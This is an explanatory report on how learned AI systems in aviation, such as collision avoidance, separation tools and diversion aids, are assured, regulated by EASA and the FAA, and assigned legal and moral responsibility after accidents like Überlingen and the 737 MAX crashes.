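Simulation lets developers try situations that would be too dangerous to stage with real aircraft. Earlier tests of ACAS Xu used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If a system got through that many independent encounters without a collision, its developers could be 95% confident that the true collision rate was below one in 500,000 encounters. This bound holds only if the simulated encounters resemble real ones. For example, if simulated crews always respond within five seconds, the results don't cover a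 crew that takes fifteen.

#### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the system receives live data and records what it would have done, but nobody acts on its decisions. Developers see how it handles real radar errors, late pilots and unusual weather without risk to the aircraft.

Suppose a separation tool runs in the background for 60 days and proposes solutions to 500 conflicts a day. If none of its 30,000 proposals is unsafe, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about one in 10,000. Tan points out that such limits depend on stated sampling assumptions and apply only to the version tested.

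Someone also has to decide which proposals were unsafe. If the tool disagrees with the controllers in 5% of conflicts, experts have 1,500 cases to review. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss cases where the tool and the controller made the same mistake.

Shadow operation cannot show what would have happened if aircraft had followed the tool's advice, because they follow the controller's instructions. If the tool would have turned an aircraft left and the controller turned it right, the developers have to simulate what would have followed the left turn. They also learn nothing about automation bias, since no controller sees the advice.

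#### Staged release

The next step is limited use, for instance as advice in one quiet sector, which expands only if the results are good. Before each stage begins, the developers should write down the conditions for continuing and for stopping. Staging is useful only if the results of one stage can delay the next. The FAA, by contrast, extended SMART across the country before a 90-day evaluation could have ended.

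Early stages provide weaker evidence than they may seem to. Suppose controllers check 10,000 pieces of advice and find none dangerous. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the tool then gave 1,000 pieces of advice a day across a whole region, about two a week would be dangerous. The trial would support wider use with controllers still checking the advice, but not removing the controllers.

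### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It joins the other methods together and shows where one depends on another. For a separation tool that advises controllers in one sector, the main claim might be that aircraft lose separation no more often than they do today. It could rest on five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
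|---|---|---|
| The operating conditions are complete | Recorded traffic and expert review | A new route or a type of aircraft missing from the recordings |
| The tool works well in those conditions | Learning assurance, simulation and shadow operation | Test cases that were too easy |
| The monitor stops unsafe advice | Formal verification and fault tests | A faulty radar feed that the tool and monitor share |
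| Controllers notice the remaining errors | Experiments that include bad advice | Automation bias after months of good advice |
| The evidence stays valid in service | Reports of errors, and new tests after each update | A change that nobody reports |

The column of possible defeats is the most useful part for a regulator. Developers tend to look for evidence that their system works, so someone independent should look for reasons it might not. A reviewer should also be less confident in the whole case than in any single claim. If the five claims are independent and the reviewer is 95% confident in each, the reviewer should be only 77% confident that all five are true.

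Published methods exist for building such arguments. Tan lists AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component in stages. Christensen and colleagues describe an argument that researchers made for ACAS Xu with a safety net, using a framework from an industry working group. In this argument, the original table is the specification, so the network counts as completely verified if it matches the table exactly. This is a strong argument about the network, but the safety case still needs separate evidence that the table prevents collisions.

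How much longer an aircraft should fly to avoid a hospital, or which of two damaged aircraft should land first, is a moral question that a safety case can't settle. The safety case can state how much weight the system gives each consideration, name the people who approved those weights and show which decisions would change if the weights were different. Without that information, a regulator could approve a moral choice without noticing it.

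### Which methods suit which decisions?

The available evidence is strongest for collision avoidance, where the inputs are few and people have already computed the answers. It is weaker for separation, although a monitor can check a proposed instruction against a fixed minimum distance. The methods can rule out bad airports for a diversion more convincingly than they can justify choosing a good one. They can also show that a system follows its priority ranking for emergencies, but people have to defend the ranking.

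| Decision | Most useful methods | What they could show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Formal verification, safety nets, simulation | The network matches its table and has certain safe properties | Whether the sensors and the table are right |
| Separation | Run-time assurance, shadow operation, staged release | Unsafe instructions don't reach the aircraft | Whether a crowded sector always has a safe fallback |
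| Diversion with a crew | Learning assurance, a monitor for hard limits, experiments with bad advice | The system rejects unusable airports, and crews catch most poor advice | Which of the usable airports is best |
| Diversion without a crew | The same monitor, simulation, a simple fallback rule | The system reaches a usable airport in the cases tested | What to do when the fallback rule is wrong |
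| Priority between emergencies | Formal verification of a written ranking, tests on cases with a clear answer | The system follows the ranking | Whether the ranking is fair |

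## What do regulators ask for before they approve such a system?

Regulators have to decide how much evidence is enough to approve a system. As of late 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has final rules for learned systems, but both can already deal with them case by case. EASA has proposed a general framework and plans its first decisions for 2027, while the FAA wants to learn from individual projects first.

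### Approval before the rules are ready

When existing rules don't cover a novel feature of a product, a regulator can write a special condition, an extra set of requirements for that feature. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition that requires the applicant to show compliance with each applicable objective in EASA's guidance and to plan the development accordingly. The guidance comes from EASA's concept papers, which aren't binding by themselves. EASA wrote in its 2023 roadmap that it was already applying the first two papers to certification projects in this way.

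Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists visual traffic detection among the uses that EASA has in view. In such a system, cameras and a neural network look for other aircraft. Suppose a company wants to sell a detector that only alerts the pilot. In Europe it would go through roughly these steps:

1. It describes what the detector does, in which conditions it works and what pilots should not use it for.
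2. It determines the AI level and the severity of a failure. The pilot still looks out of the window and decides what to do, so the detector is Level 1, and missing an aircraft might count as a minor or major failure.
3. It assesses safety, security and ethics.
4. It gathers evidence for each objective that applies, for example that the training pictures include gliders, low sun and aircraft seen against hills.
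5. After approval, it monitors the detector in service and investigates if performance drops.

In the United States, a company would tell the FAA early that its product contains AI. They would then work out criteria in an issue paper, a document for that one project. The FAA records the final criteria in special conditions, which can guide later projects. The criteria therefore fit a real product, but the company has to start designing without knowing what evidence the FAA will accept. The FAA acknowledges that this uncertainty keeps products off the market.

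### What EASA proposes for Levels 1 and 2

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025), the proposal prepares for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming", which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes it as "a new set of detailed specifications" for AI trustworthiness. The specifications are meant to apply to every part of aviation, from aircraft to air traffic control.

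Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article from a publisher on aviation training, quotes EASA and the training company CAE on what applicants would have to do:

- *Risk assessment.* Before asking for authorisation, they would have to consider ordinary failures as well as hazards specific to AI.
- *AI assurance.* They would define the operating conditions and show that the training and test data represent them. The data sets would have to be independent of each other, and the applicant would have to keep a record of where the data came from.
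- *Human factors.* Users would have to understand the system's limits and be able to intervene safely.
- *Ethics.* Applicants would have to manage bias and fairness, particularly if the system uses personal data.
- *Monitoring.* They would set measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep records that investigators can use.

EASA told Halldale that it is "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems". It would also prohibit safety-related systems from learning in operation. For instance, a diversion aid could not adjust its ranking after each flight. Its developer would have to retrain it on the ground, test the new version and document the change.

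EASA has told other aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It wants them to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to rules that might give AI even limited operational authority. It told Halldale that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority". This would rule out Level 2 AI, which can act while the crew watches. The association also wants regulators to reject "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can trace, and to certify AI to the same standards as other equipment.

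Asking for the same level of safety is reasonable, but a ban on untraceable decisions would exclude most neural networks. It would exclude even those for ACAS Xu, which engineers can check against a table. The association's objection is stronger for a diversion system, which has no such table.

### How the demands grow with level and severity

EASA would adjust its demands both to the AI level and to how much harm a failure could do. For severity, it would use the development levels that already exist for aircraft software, and a similar scale for air traffic software. The AI level mainly changes what the applicant has to show about people. For a system that handles diversions, the demands might grow like this:

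| Level | What the system does | What the applicant also has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ranks airports for the crew | The crew understand the ranking and its limits |
| 2 | Selects an airport and starts the turn | The crew get a clear alert and can override the turn in time |
| 3A | Flies there, and alerts a remote person if it needs help | The remote person can understand the situation and intervene in time |
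| 3B | Flies there without anyone | Something else can do the job of a watchful person |

The newer concept paper introduced the split of Level 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about that paper, explains that every applicant would have to classify the system and assess its safety, security and ethics in full. The depth of the remaining work would depend on the level and the severity.

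Errors will often be more severe in higher-level systems. If a Level 1 aid recommends a closed airport, the crew have a chance to notice, so its maker can argue that the error's severity is only "minor" or "major". The same error could destroy the aircraft if the software were flying it with nobody watching. EASA's initial limit on severity would therefore exclude many Level 3 systems even if the proposal covered that level.

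EASA would apply similar reasoning to AI tools that airlines and other approved organisations use on the ground. A tool might need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, the organisation would have to show that the tool is reliable enough for the risk. A dispatcher who glances at an AI-selected alternate airport and accepts it has not independently verified the choice. EASA would need to define verification strictly, because automation bias could otherwise let tools avoid approval without anyone properly checking their output.

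### What the ethics assessment covers

Waller, who represents EASA in Southeast Asia, gives an outline of the ethics assessment. Some of its objectives would apply from Level 1 and others only from Level 2. The applicant would have to consider:

- whether the system protects personal data
- whether it treats some people unfairly
- whether people could become attached to it
- its effects on society and the environment
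- which new skills staff will need, and which existing skills they may lose

The developer of a diversion aid trained on past flights would have to protect the data of the crews who flew them. The European Cockpit Association goes further and wants companies to use such data only with pilots' collective consent. The developer would also have to consider whether crews might forget how to compare airports without the aid. Waller's outline moves over-reliance from the ethics assessment to human factors, where experiments can measure it.

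None of these headings directly covers how to distribute physical risk among people. A developer could protect everyone's data, train the crews and avoid discrimination, and still give any weight to a bystander's death in a forced landing. EASA wants authorities to consider fairness where AI may influence safety-related decisions, so they would have grounds to ask about that weight. But the published outline gives no guidance on how an applicant should justify it.

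### The concept paper on Level 3

EASA gave people ten weeks, until 12 August 2026, to comment on Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper. The previous issue covered machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. The new one adds Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from stored knowledge and logic. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Proposed Issue 03 also includes large language models under strict limits.

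Reinforcement learning needs different evidence because an agent learns from simulated situations instead of labelled pictures. The developer has to show that these situations are correct, complete and representative of real operations. For example, an agent that keeps aircraft apart might have practised on thousands of conflicts but never with a failed radio. The developer also has to show that the agent copes with situations it was not trained on.

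#### Oversight without a person on board

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI, which is hard to provide when nobody is present. Under the concept paper, a remote person could provide it by intervening when the system raises an alert. The person then doesn't have to watch a screen for hours, but this arrangement depends on the system detecting its own problem. The aid in Zhang's experiment, for example, had no data that could have triggered an alert about Hanover.

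Where no human is involved, EASA proposes "delegated oversight", in which a separate system replaces the human monitor. That system would also need assurance. If it relied on machine learning too, the regulator would have to solve the original assurance problem twice. A simpler system would be easier to verify but would have the same limits as a run-time monitor.

The FAA wants researchers to explain why run-time assurance shouldn't use the backup as the main system if the backup can guarantee safety. One answer is that a safe backup may waste fuel. That answer doesn't help with diversions, because a diversion may have no safe default for the backup to choose.

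#### Credit for the lives a system might save

Certification usually considers the harm a failure could do and gives no credit for accidents a system prevents. In the concept paper, EASA proposes to change this with a "net safety benefit". If an applicant shows that a system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required development level by one step, for example from B to C. A special EASA board would judge each case. EASA would not lower the level for the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set minimum.

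This could help a system that takes over from a collapsed pilot. The weak point is the evidence, because real emergencies and false activations may both be too rare to measure before the system enters service. The concept paper would also allow evidence from shadow operation, which could help measure false activations but would show less about how many lives the system would save.

EASA published the concept paper well before it expects to approve pilotless airliners. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals for Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and the first for Level 3B in 2050. These dates are forecasts and do not legally limit when EASA can approve a system.

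### The European timetable and the AI Act

In EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its AI rules, the agency divides the work into four parts. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) gives the planned dates:

| Part of the work | Planned date |
|---|---|
| General framework for trustworthy AI | EASA decision in 2027 |
| Accepted methods and guidance | EASA decision in 2027 |
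| Changes to rules in the areas named by the AI Act | Consultation in 2026, final rules in 2027 |
| Changes in other areas, such as aerodromes | Final rules in 2028 |

The November 2025 proposal was open for comment for three months, and EASA still has to turn it into a final decision. A further proposal, due in 2026, would connect the general requirements to existing aviation rules. When EASA listed its AI work for aviation authorities in September 2026, it included the November 2025 proposal but not the one due in 2026.

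EASA can adopt the framework and guidance itself, but the European Commission has to approve changes to existing regulations, which can take a long time. EASA began work in December 2019 on letting airliners in Europe use ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, as an alternative to the current TCAS II. It consulted the public in May 2023, and the Commission adopted the regulation in March 2025, more than five years after the work began. The FAA regards ACAS X as a product of machine learning, so this is one of the few such systems to have gone through a full change in the law. EASA hopes to amend far more rules for AI within about three years.

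#### Why the delay to the AI Act matters little here

The AI Act, a general law that entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight. Aircraft makers don't have to apply these requirements directly. Instead, Article 108 of the Act changes the EU's basic aviation law so that new aviation rules must take them into account. EASA's proposal is meant to do this, so makers would meet the requirements through aviation certification.

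The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements and also amends the basic aviation law. According to IntuitionLabs, a software company that tracks the Act, the requirements will apply to AI in regulated products by 2 August 2028 at the latest.

The postponement gives EASA more time if its work runs late, but it doesn't by itself delay the aviation rules. In its latest timetable, EASA still planned those rules for 2027, but it drew up the timetable before negotiators had agreed on the Omnibus, so it could still move the dates. Meanwhile, special conditions continue to apply to individual projects.

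### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA signed its AI roadmap in July 2024. The agency wants to treat AI as a computer, start with low-risk uses, and rely on existing rules wherever they work. It would handle a confusing display or a slow override as an ordinary human-factors problem unless AI adds a new risk. EASA, by contrast, is writing human-factors requirements specifically for AI.

The FAA also avoids the word "trust" in the roadmap, because it considers it misleading to describe AI in human terms. EASA calls its framework "AI trustworthiness" and describes some Level 2 systems as teammates. Both agencies still expect the company to supply the evidence.

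The FAA set out several further steps in the roadmap:

- a draft policy statement by the end of 2024, telling companies to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early
- a draft memo at the same time, listing points to consider in each project
- position papers in early 2026 on uses where the FAA's policy had become stable
- formal advisory circulars, with no date

The FAA thought that methods for the most critical learned systems might be ready in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. It gave no date for systems that keep learning in service, which it expected to remain a research topic for more than three years.

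The FAA and NASA are also studying whether applicants could argue that a system has three properties instead of following the usual software process. *Intent* means that the system's specified behaviour is what people want. *Correctness* means that the system behaves as specified. *Innocuity* means that anything else it does is harmless. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI, since nobody can list everything a neural network might do.

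Intent could be just as difficult for a diversion system. As part of the safety argument, an applicant would have to justify a moral choice by explaining why the specified balance between flying time and hospital care is the right one.

The roadmap is mostly about equipment on aircraft. It leaves out AI that makes the use of airspace more efficient, which is the purpose of SMART. The FAA runs air traffic control and regulates aviation, so it is both SMART's customer and its safety authority. It was preparing a separate strategy for its other uses of AI. EASA's proposal covers air traffic management from the start.

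### The joint industry standard

Companies also need agreed ways to meet regulators' requirements. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International, based in the United States, are writing a joint standard for developing learned systems, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. It is supposed to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software, though in 2025 the draft covered only minor and major failure conditions.

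The group published a statement of concerns about AI in aviation in 2021. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a June workshop on open-source software for safety-critical systems, listed the standard as work in progress, with publication planned for the end of 2026. Even once it is published, companies cannot assume that following it will be enough, because each regulator still has to accept it as a way to comply and may add conditions.

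A shared standard would save a company from preparing different evidence for the United States and Europe. The FAA supports the work for this reason and also wants to develop common methods with ICAO. ICAO's rules of the air still give final authority to a pilot in command. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has included EASA's special condition on machine learning in a consultation about a UK version, which suggests that it may follow the European approach for individual projects. EASA suggests that other countries start with the same questions about a system's purpose, its limits and the role of humans, but does not ask them to copy its rules.

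### What neither regulator offers yet

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Proposed rules for Levels 1 and 2, and a draft concept paper on Level 3 | A roadmap of principles and planned steps |
| Route for projects today | Special conditions based on the concept papers | Issue papers, then special conditions |
| General approach | New requirements for AI | Existing regulations, with new guidance where needed |
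| Human factors | Requirements that depend on the AI level | Existing requirements unless AI adds a new risk |
| Ethics | A separate assessment | Outside the roadmap, except where it affects safety |
| Air traffic systems | Included | Tools for efficiency excluded |
| Learning in operation | Prohibited at first for safety-related systems | A research topic |

EASA and the FAA both lack a complete route to approval for an AI system with final authority over a flight. EASA's material on Level 3 is still a draft, and its proposed rules stop at Level 2. The FAA has no accepted method for the most critical learned systems. Neither regulator has said what evidence would justify the software's choice among several usable landing places when it can't get human input.

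The software would also need legal permission to break a rule in an emergency, as a pilot may. EASA lists 17 regulations and sets of rules that it intends to amend for AI, from aircraft design to controller licensing. The European rules of the air, which give the pilot in command final authority, are not on the list. EASA based this work on its guidance for Levels 1 and 2, where a person remains in charge, so it did not need to include the rules of the air. Lawmakers would have to change those rules before an AI system could take over the pilot's authority.

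## Who answers when a machine's decision causes harm?

After an accident, people use the word "responsible" for at least four different things:

- *Responsibility for the task.* Someone had the job of keeping the aircraft apart or choosing the airport.
- *Moral blame.* Someone acted wrongly, and could have known better and done otherwise.
- *Criminal guilt.* A court finds that someone committed an offence, such as negligent homicide.
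- *Liability to pay.* Someone owes the victims money, sometimes without having done anything wrong.

A machine can take over the task, but the other three can only fall on people, companies or governments, or on nobody. They are often split among different parties.

### What the airline owes its passengers

On most international flights, passengers can claim against the airline under the Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty. An injured passenger has to show that an accident on board, or while boarding or leaving the aircraft, caused the injury, but does not have to show that anyone made a mistake. The airline must pay proven losses up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies), or a little over $200,000, unless the passenger was partly at fault. It must also pay proven losses above that limit unless it proves that it and its staff and agents were not negligent, or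 that someone else was solely to blame.

If an AI aid sends a flight to an unsuitable runway and a passenger's losses come to $1 million, the airline owes the first $200,000 or so whatever the software did. To avoid paying the rest, it might argue that it trained its crews well and used the aid only as approved. The treaty has no rule on whether a software error counts as the airline's own negligence. The airline can try to recover the money from the software's maker, so the passenger doesn't have to explain how a neural network failed. People on the ground must rely on national law.

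### Three countries' rulings on Überlingen

Courts in Switzerland, Germany and Spain each held different parties to account for the 2002 collision.

In September 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the air traffic control company, of negligent homicide. Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* reports that three managers received suspended 12-month sentences for tolerating a single controller on duty. A project leader for the maintenance work was fined. The managers had blamed the controllers' conduct, but according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*, the judge replied that none of the accused could excuse themselves "with the idea that another person could have prevented the disaster".

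The court acquitted four others, including a controller who had been on a break. SKYbrary's *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002* (2022) adds that prosecutors did not charge the head of Skyguide, because he had not known about conditions in the organisation and had no "direct responsibility". The controller on duty never stood trial; a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004.

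A court in Constance also held Germany responsible for the collision, because Germany had asked Skyguide to control that part of its airspace but had never effectively transferred this state task. The court ruled that Germany owed the Tupolev's airline compensation, as DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reports.

In Barcelona, the families of 30 victims sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American makers of the TCAS units. Starrantino and Finocchiaro (2012), in *The Überlingen Case*, give the first two awards:

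| Court | Who was at fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First court, 2010 | Skyguide 60%, the pilot 20%, the makers 20% | About $10.5 million |
| Appeal court, 2012 | The makers alone | About $66.5 million |
| Supreme Court, 2015 | The makers and Skyguide | ACSS's payments halved |

ACSS benefited from Arizona law, which divides damages by fault, but Honeywell was subject to New Jersey law, which doesn't let a company split damages with someone outside the case.

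The Supreme Court accepted two of the three defects the families alleged (Rodríguez Fernández, 2015, *La responsabilidad internacional del fabricante por productos*). It agreed that the TCAS units should have reversed their advisories when the Tupolev kept descending, and that the pilot's manual did not make clear that TCAS took priority over a controller. The court rejected the third claim, that the makers should have installed better software, because they had to build the version the FAA had approved (Tribunal Supremo, 2015, *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015*). Engineers had proposed an improvement in 2000, but the FAA did not approve a revised form of it until April 2009.

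Makers of learned systems could use the same defence. If a company has a safer network but the regulator hasn't yet approved it, a court might excuse the company for continuing to sell the old one.

The Supreme Court also let stand a finding that the Tupolev's crew were not at fault, although German investigators had listed the crew's descent among the causes. The controller had seemed to understand the situation, and the manual was unclear. A person's action can thus help to cause an accident without making that person legally at fault.

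### The 737 MAX cases

The US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States in January 2021. It alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS, according to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a Fifth Circuit appeals court ruling. Boeing admitted responsibility under an agreement that postponed prosecution, but in 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken it. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal.

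In May 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute Boeing after all. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued a jury might acquit the company entirely. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case that November because he thought he had no power to refuse, but he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public".

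The appeals court rejected the families' challenge on 31 March 2026 and declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The Justice Department can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

Boeing agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion, which Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) breaks down as follows:

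- $243.6 million as a fine
- $444.5 million for the victims' families, or about $1.3 million for each of the 346 people killed
- $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes

Civil claims have continued separately. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026).

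The criminal charge concerned deceiving the regulator, not designing MCAS badly or causing deaths. A company that told the FAA the truth about its neural network's limits would not commit this offence, even if the network later caused a crash. Prosecutors would need another charge and would probably have to prove that someone had been careless about a fault nobody had noticed.

### The new European product liability law

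*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider any ability to keep learning after sale and, for a product meant to prevent harm, any failure to do so. Several rules would help someone hurt by a learned system:

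- *Evidence.* If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes a defect.
- *Complexity.* If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely, the court must presume it. The company can try to rebut this.
- *Shared fault.* The maker's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because a controller also made a mistake. This is the opposite of the Arizona rule that halved ACSS's payments.
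- *Updates.* A maker that controls the software can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the fault.

The maker isn't liable if the defect results from complying with legal requirements, a defence similar to the one that succeeded in Spain. It also isn't liable if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time wasn't enough for anyone to discover the defect. A company might argue that no known method would have found the input that caused its network's error. The injured person could reply that a verification program, like those used on the ACAS Xu networks, would have found it.

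The directive compensates people and excludes property used only for professional purposes, so an airline can't use it to recover the cost of a wrecked aircraft. The right to compensation also generally expires after 10 years, although an airliner may fly for 30.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made negligence claims easier to bring, including against organisations that use AI. In some cases, courts could have presumed that the negligence caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement. National laws therefore still govern negligence claims, and a passenger may find it easier to sue a tool's maker than the air traffic control provider that used it badly.

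### Ten seconds to judge an instruction

In a hypothetical case, a controller has 12 aircraft on her screen. An AI tool proposes turning one of them left, and she has ten seconds to accept or reject the turn. She needs two seconds to check the new course against each other aircraft, so she can check only 5 of the other 11. The tool has been right all year, and she accepts. The turn leads towards an aircraft she had no time to check. TCAS prevents a collision, but the sudden manoeuvre seriously injures a passenger.

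#### Matthias: perhaps nobody is to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias set out the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 article, *The Responsibility Gap*. His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they could sufficiently predict and control it.
2. With an ordinary machine, the maker or the operator has this control.
3. A learned system's behaviour comes from training, and neither of them can predict it in every situation.
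4. For some harms, therefore, nobody meets the conditions for blame.

In the controller's case, no programmer chose the left turn, the tests did not reveal the error, and the controller could not fully check the proposal.

One reply is that people can control a risk without predicting how it will cause harm. The Skyguide managers did not know which night a lone controller would miss a conflict, but they could have put two controllers on duty. Similarly, someone decided that ten seconds was enough to check the tool's advice. If that person never tested this, or ignored a poor result, they are to blame even though they couldn't foresee the left turn.

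This reply doesn't cover a case where everyone took reasonable care and a very rare error still caused harm. One could compare that to a part that breaks despite proper inspection, for which it may be right to blame nobody. Someone who accepts Matthias's argument could answer that a broken part doesn't choose between options. If a person had chosen that turn carelessly, we would blame that person, but when a machine chooses it, there seems to be nobody to blame. Compensation doesn't remove this difference, because it pays the passenger without identifying anyone who did wrong.

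The responsibility gap is also narrower for systems that stop learning before they enter service, because the developer can test the exact version that controllers will use. EASA's proposed ban on learning in operation would therefore clarify responsibility as well as make testing easier.

#### Elish: blame falls on the controller

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies technology and society, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can unfairly take the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the crash of Air France 447, after which public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation's role.

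The controller is highly vulnerable to blame when a machine's decision causes harm. She is on record as having pressed "accept", and the maker can say that the tool only gives advice. Her approval looks like a decision, even though she had time to check less than half of what mattered.

The person closest to the machine can still be at fault. Someone who had two minutes to respond and ignored a clear warning would deserve some blame. But courts don't always blame the nearest person. A Swiss court convicted managers, and Spanish courts cleared a crew.

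A practical check is to give other trained controllers the same proposal and the same ten seconds, without telling them that it is faulty. If 18 out of 20 reject it, her mistake needs explaining. If only 2 do, punishing her would be unfair, and the provider should change the procedure.

Matthias and Elish could both be right about the same accident. When nobody clearly deserves the blame, it is tempting to put it on the person whose name is in the log. For the controller, the four kinds of responsibility would probably work out like this:

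| Question | Probable answer |
|---|---|
| Who had the task? | The controller |
| Who deserves moral blame? | Mainly those who set the ten-second limit, if they knew or should have known that it was too short |
| Who is criminally guilty? | Possibly a manager, if a court finds serious negligence, and possibly nobody |
| Who pays the passenger? | The airline first, which may then claim against the provider or the maker |

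### Why reporting depends on the answer

Aviation relies on staff to report their own mistakes. Under the EU's reporting rules (Regulation 376/2014), staff should not face punishment for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but gross negligence and deliberate violations remain punishable. This approach is known as "just culture".

A controller who accepts bad advice from an AI system and corrects the mistake a minute later may be the only person who noticed it. If her employer would blame her for accepting the advice, she has a good reason not to report it, and the developer may never learn of the system's error.

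Employers can also undermine just culture with an unrealistic rule. If the manual requires controllers to verify every proposal but the tool allows only ten seconds to do so, almost everyone will break the rule daily, and any of them could then be punished after an accident. Before the tool enters service, regulators should decide how much checking they expect and test whether controllers can do it.

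Managers and engineers also need protection when they report problems. Starrantino and Finocchiaro write that the convicted Skyguide employees could have fixed known safety problems but did not. The head of the company avoided charges partly because he had not known about them. If people conclude that knowing about a problem exposes them to prosecution, they may stop asking what is wrong with a system. Just culture should protect people who report a problem, but not those who ignore the report.

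Complete immunity would also be hard to defend to victims. Swissinfo reports that a relative of people killed at Überlingen welcomed the verdicts as a warning to others rather than punishment.

### What investigators would need to see

Accident investigators can already study radar data, radio calls and recordings from the aircraft. To find out why a learned system proposed a left turn, they would also need:

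- the exact version of the model and its settings
- every input as the model received it, with the time
- the output, including the options it rejected and their scores
- any warning that the system was outside its operational design domain
- what appeared on the controller's screen, when it appeared and what she pressed

If investigators have the saved model and the inputs it received, they can run it again and check that it gives the same answer. They can then change one input at a time. For example, if the model proposed a left turn but stops proposing it once they correct another aircraft's height, the fault may lie in the radar data. If it proposes the turn whatever the height, its training is a more likely cause. An explanation the system writes afterwards is weaker evidence, because it may not match how the model reached its answer.

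Storage is a minor problem for a separation tool. Recording 20 four-byte numbers for each of 200 aircraft every second takes about 1.4 gigabytes a day. A camera system that takes ten uncompressed 2-megabyte pictures a second produces 72 gigabytes an hour, so its designers might have to keep full pictures only around unusual events. They would need a trigger that also works when the system fails to detect its own error.

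The same records could expose the controller to punishment or a lawsuit, so regulators have to decide who may use them and for what purpose. They could give victims' lawyers the model's inputs and outputs but restrict access to recordings of the controller's voice and screen. However, a court may need the screen recording to establish that she had only ten seconds.
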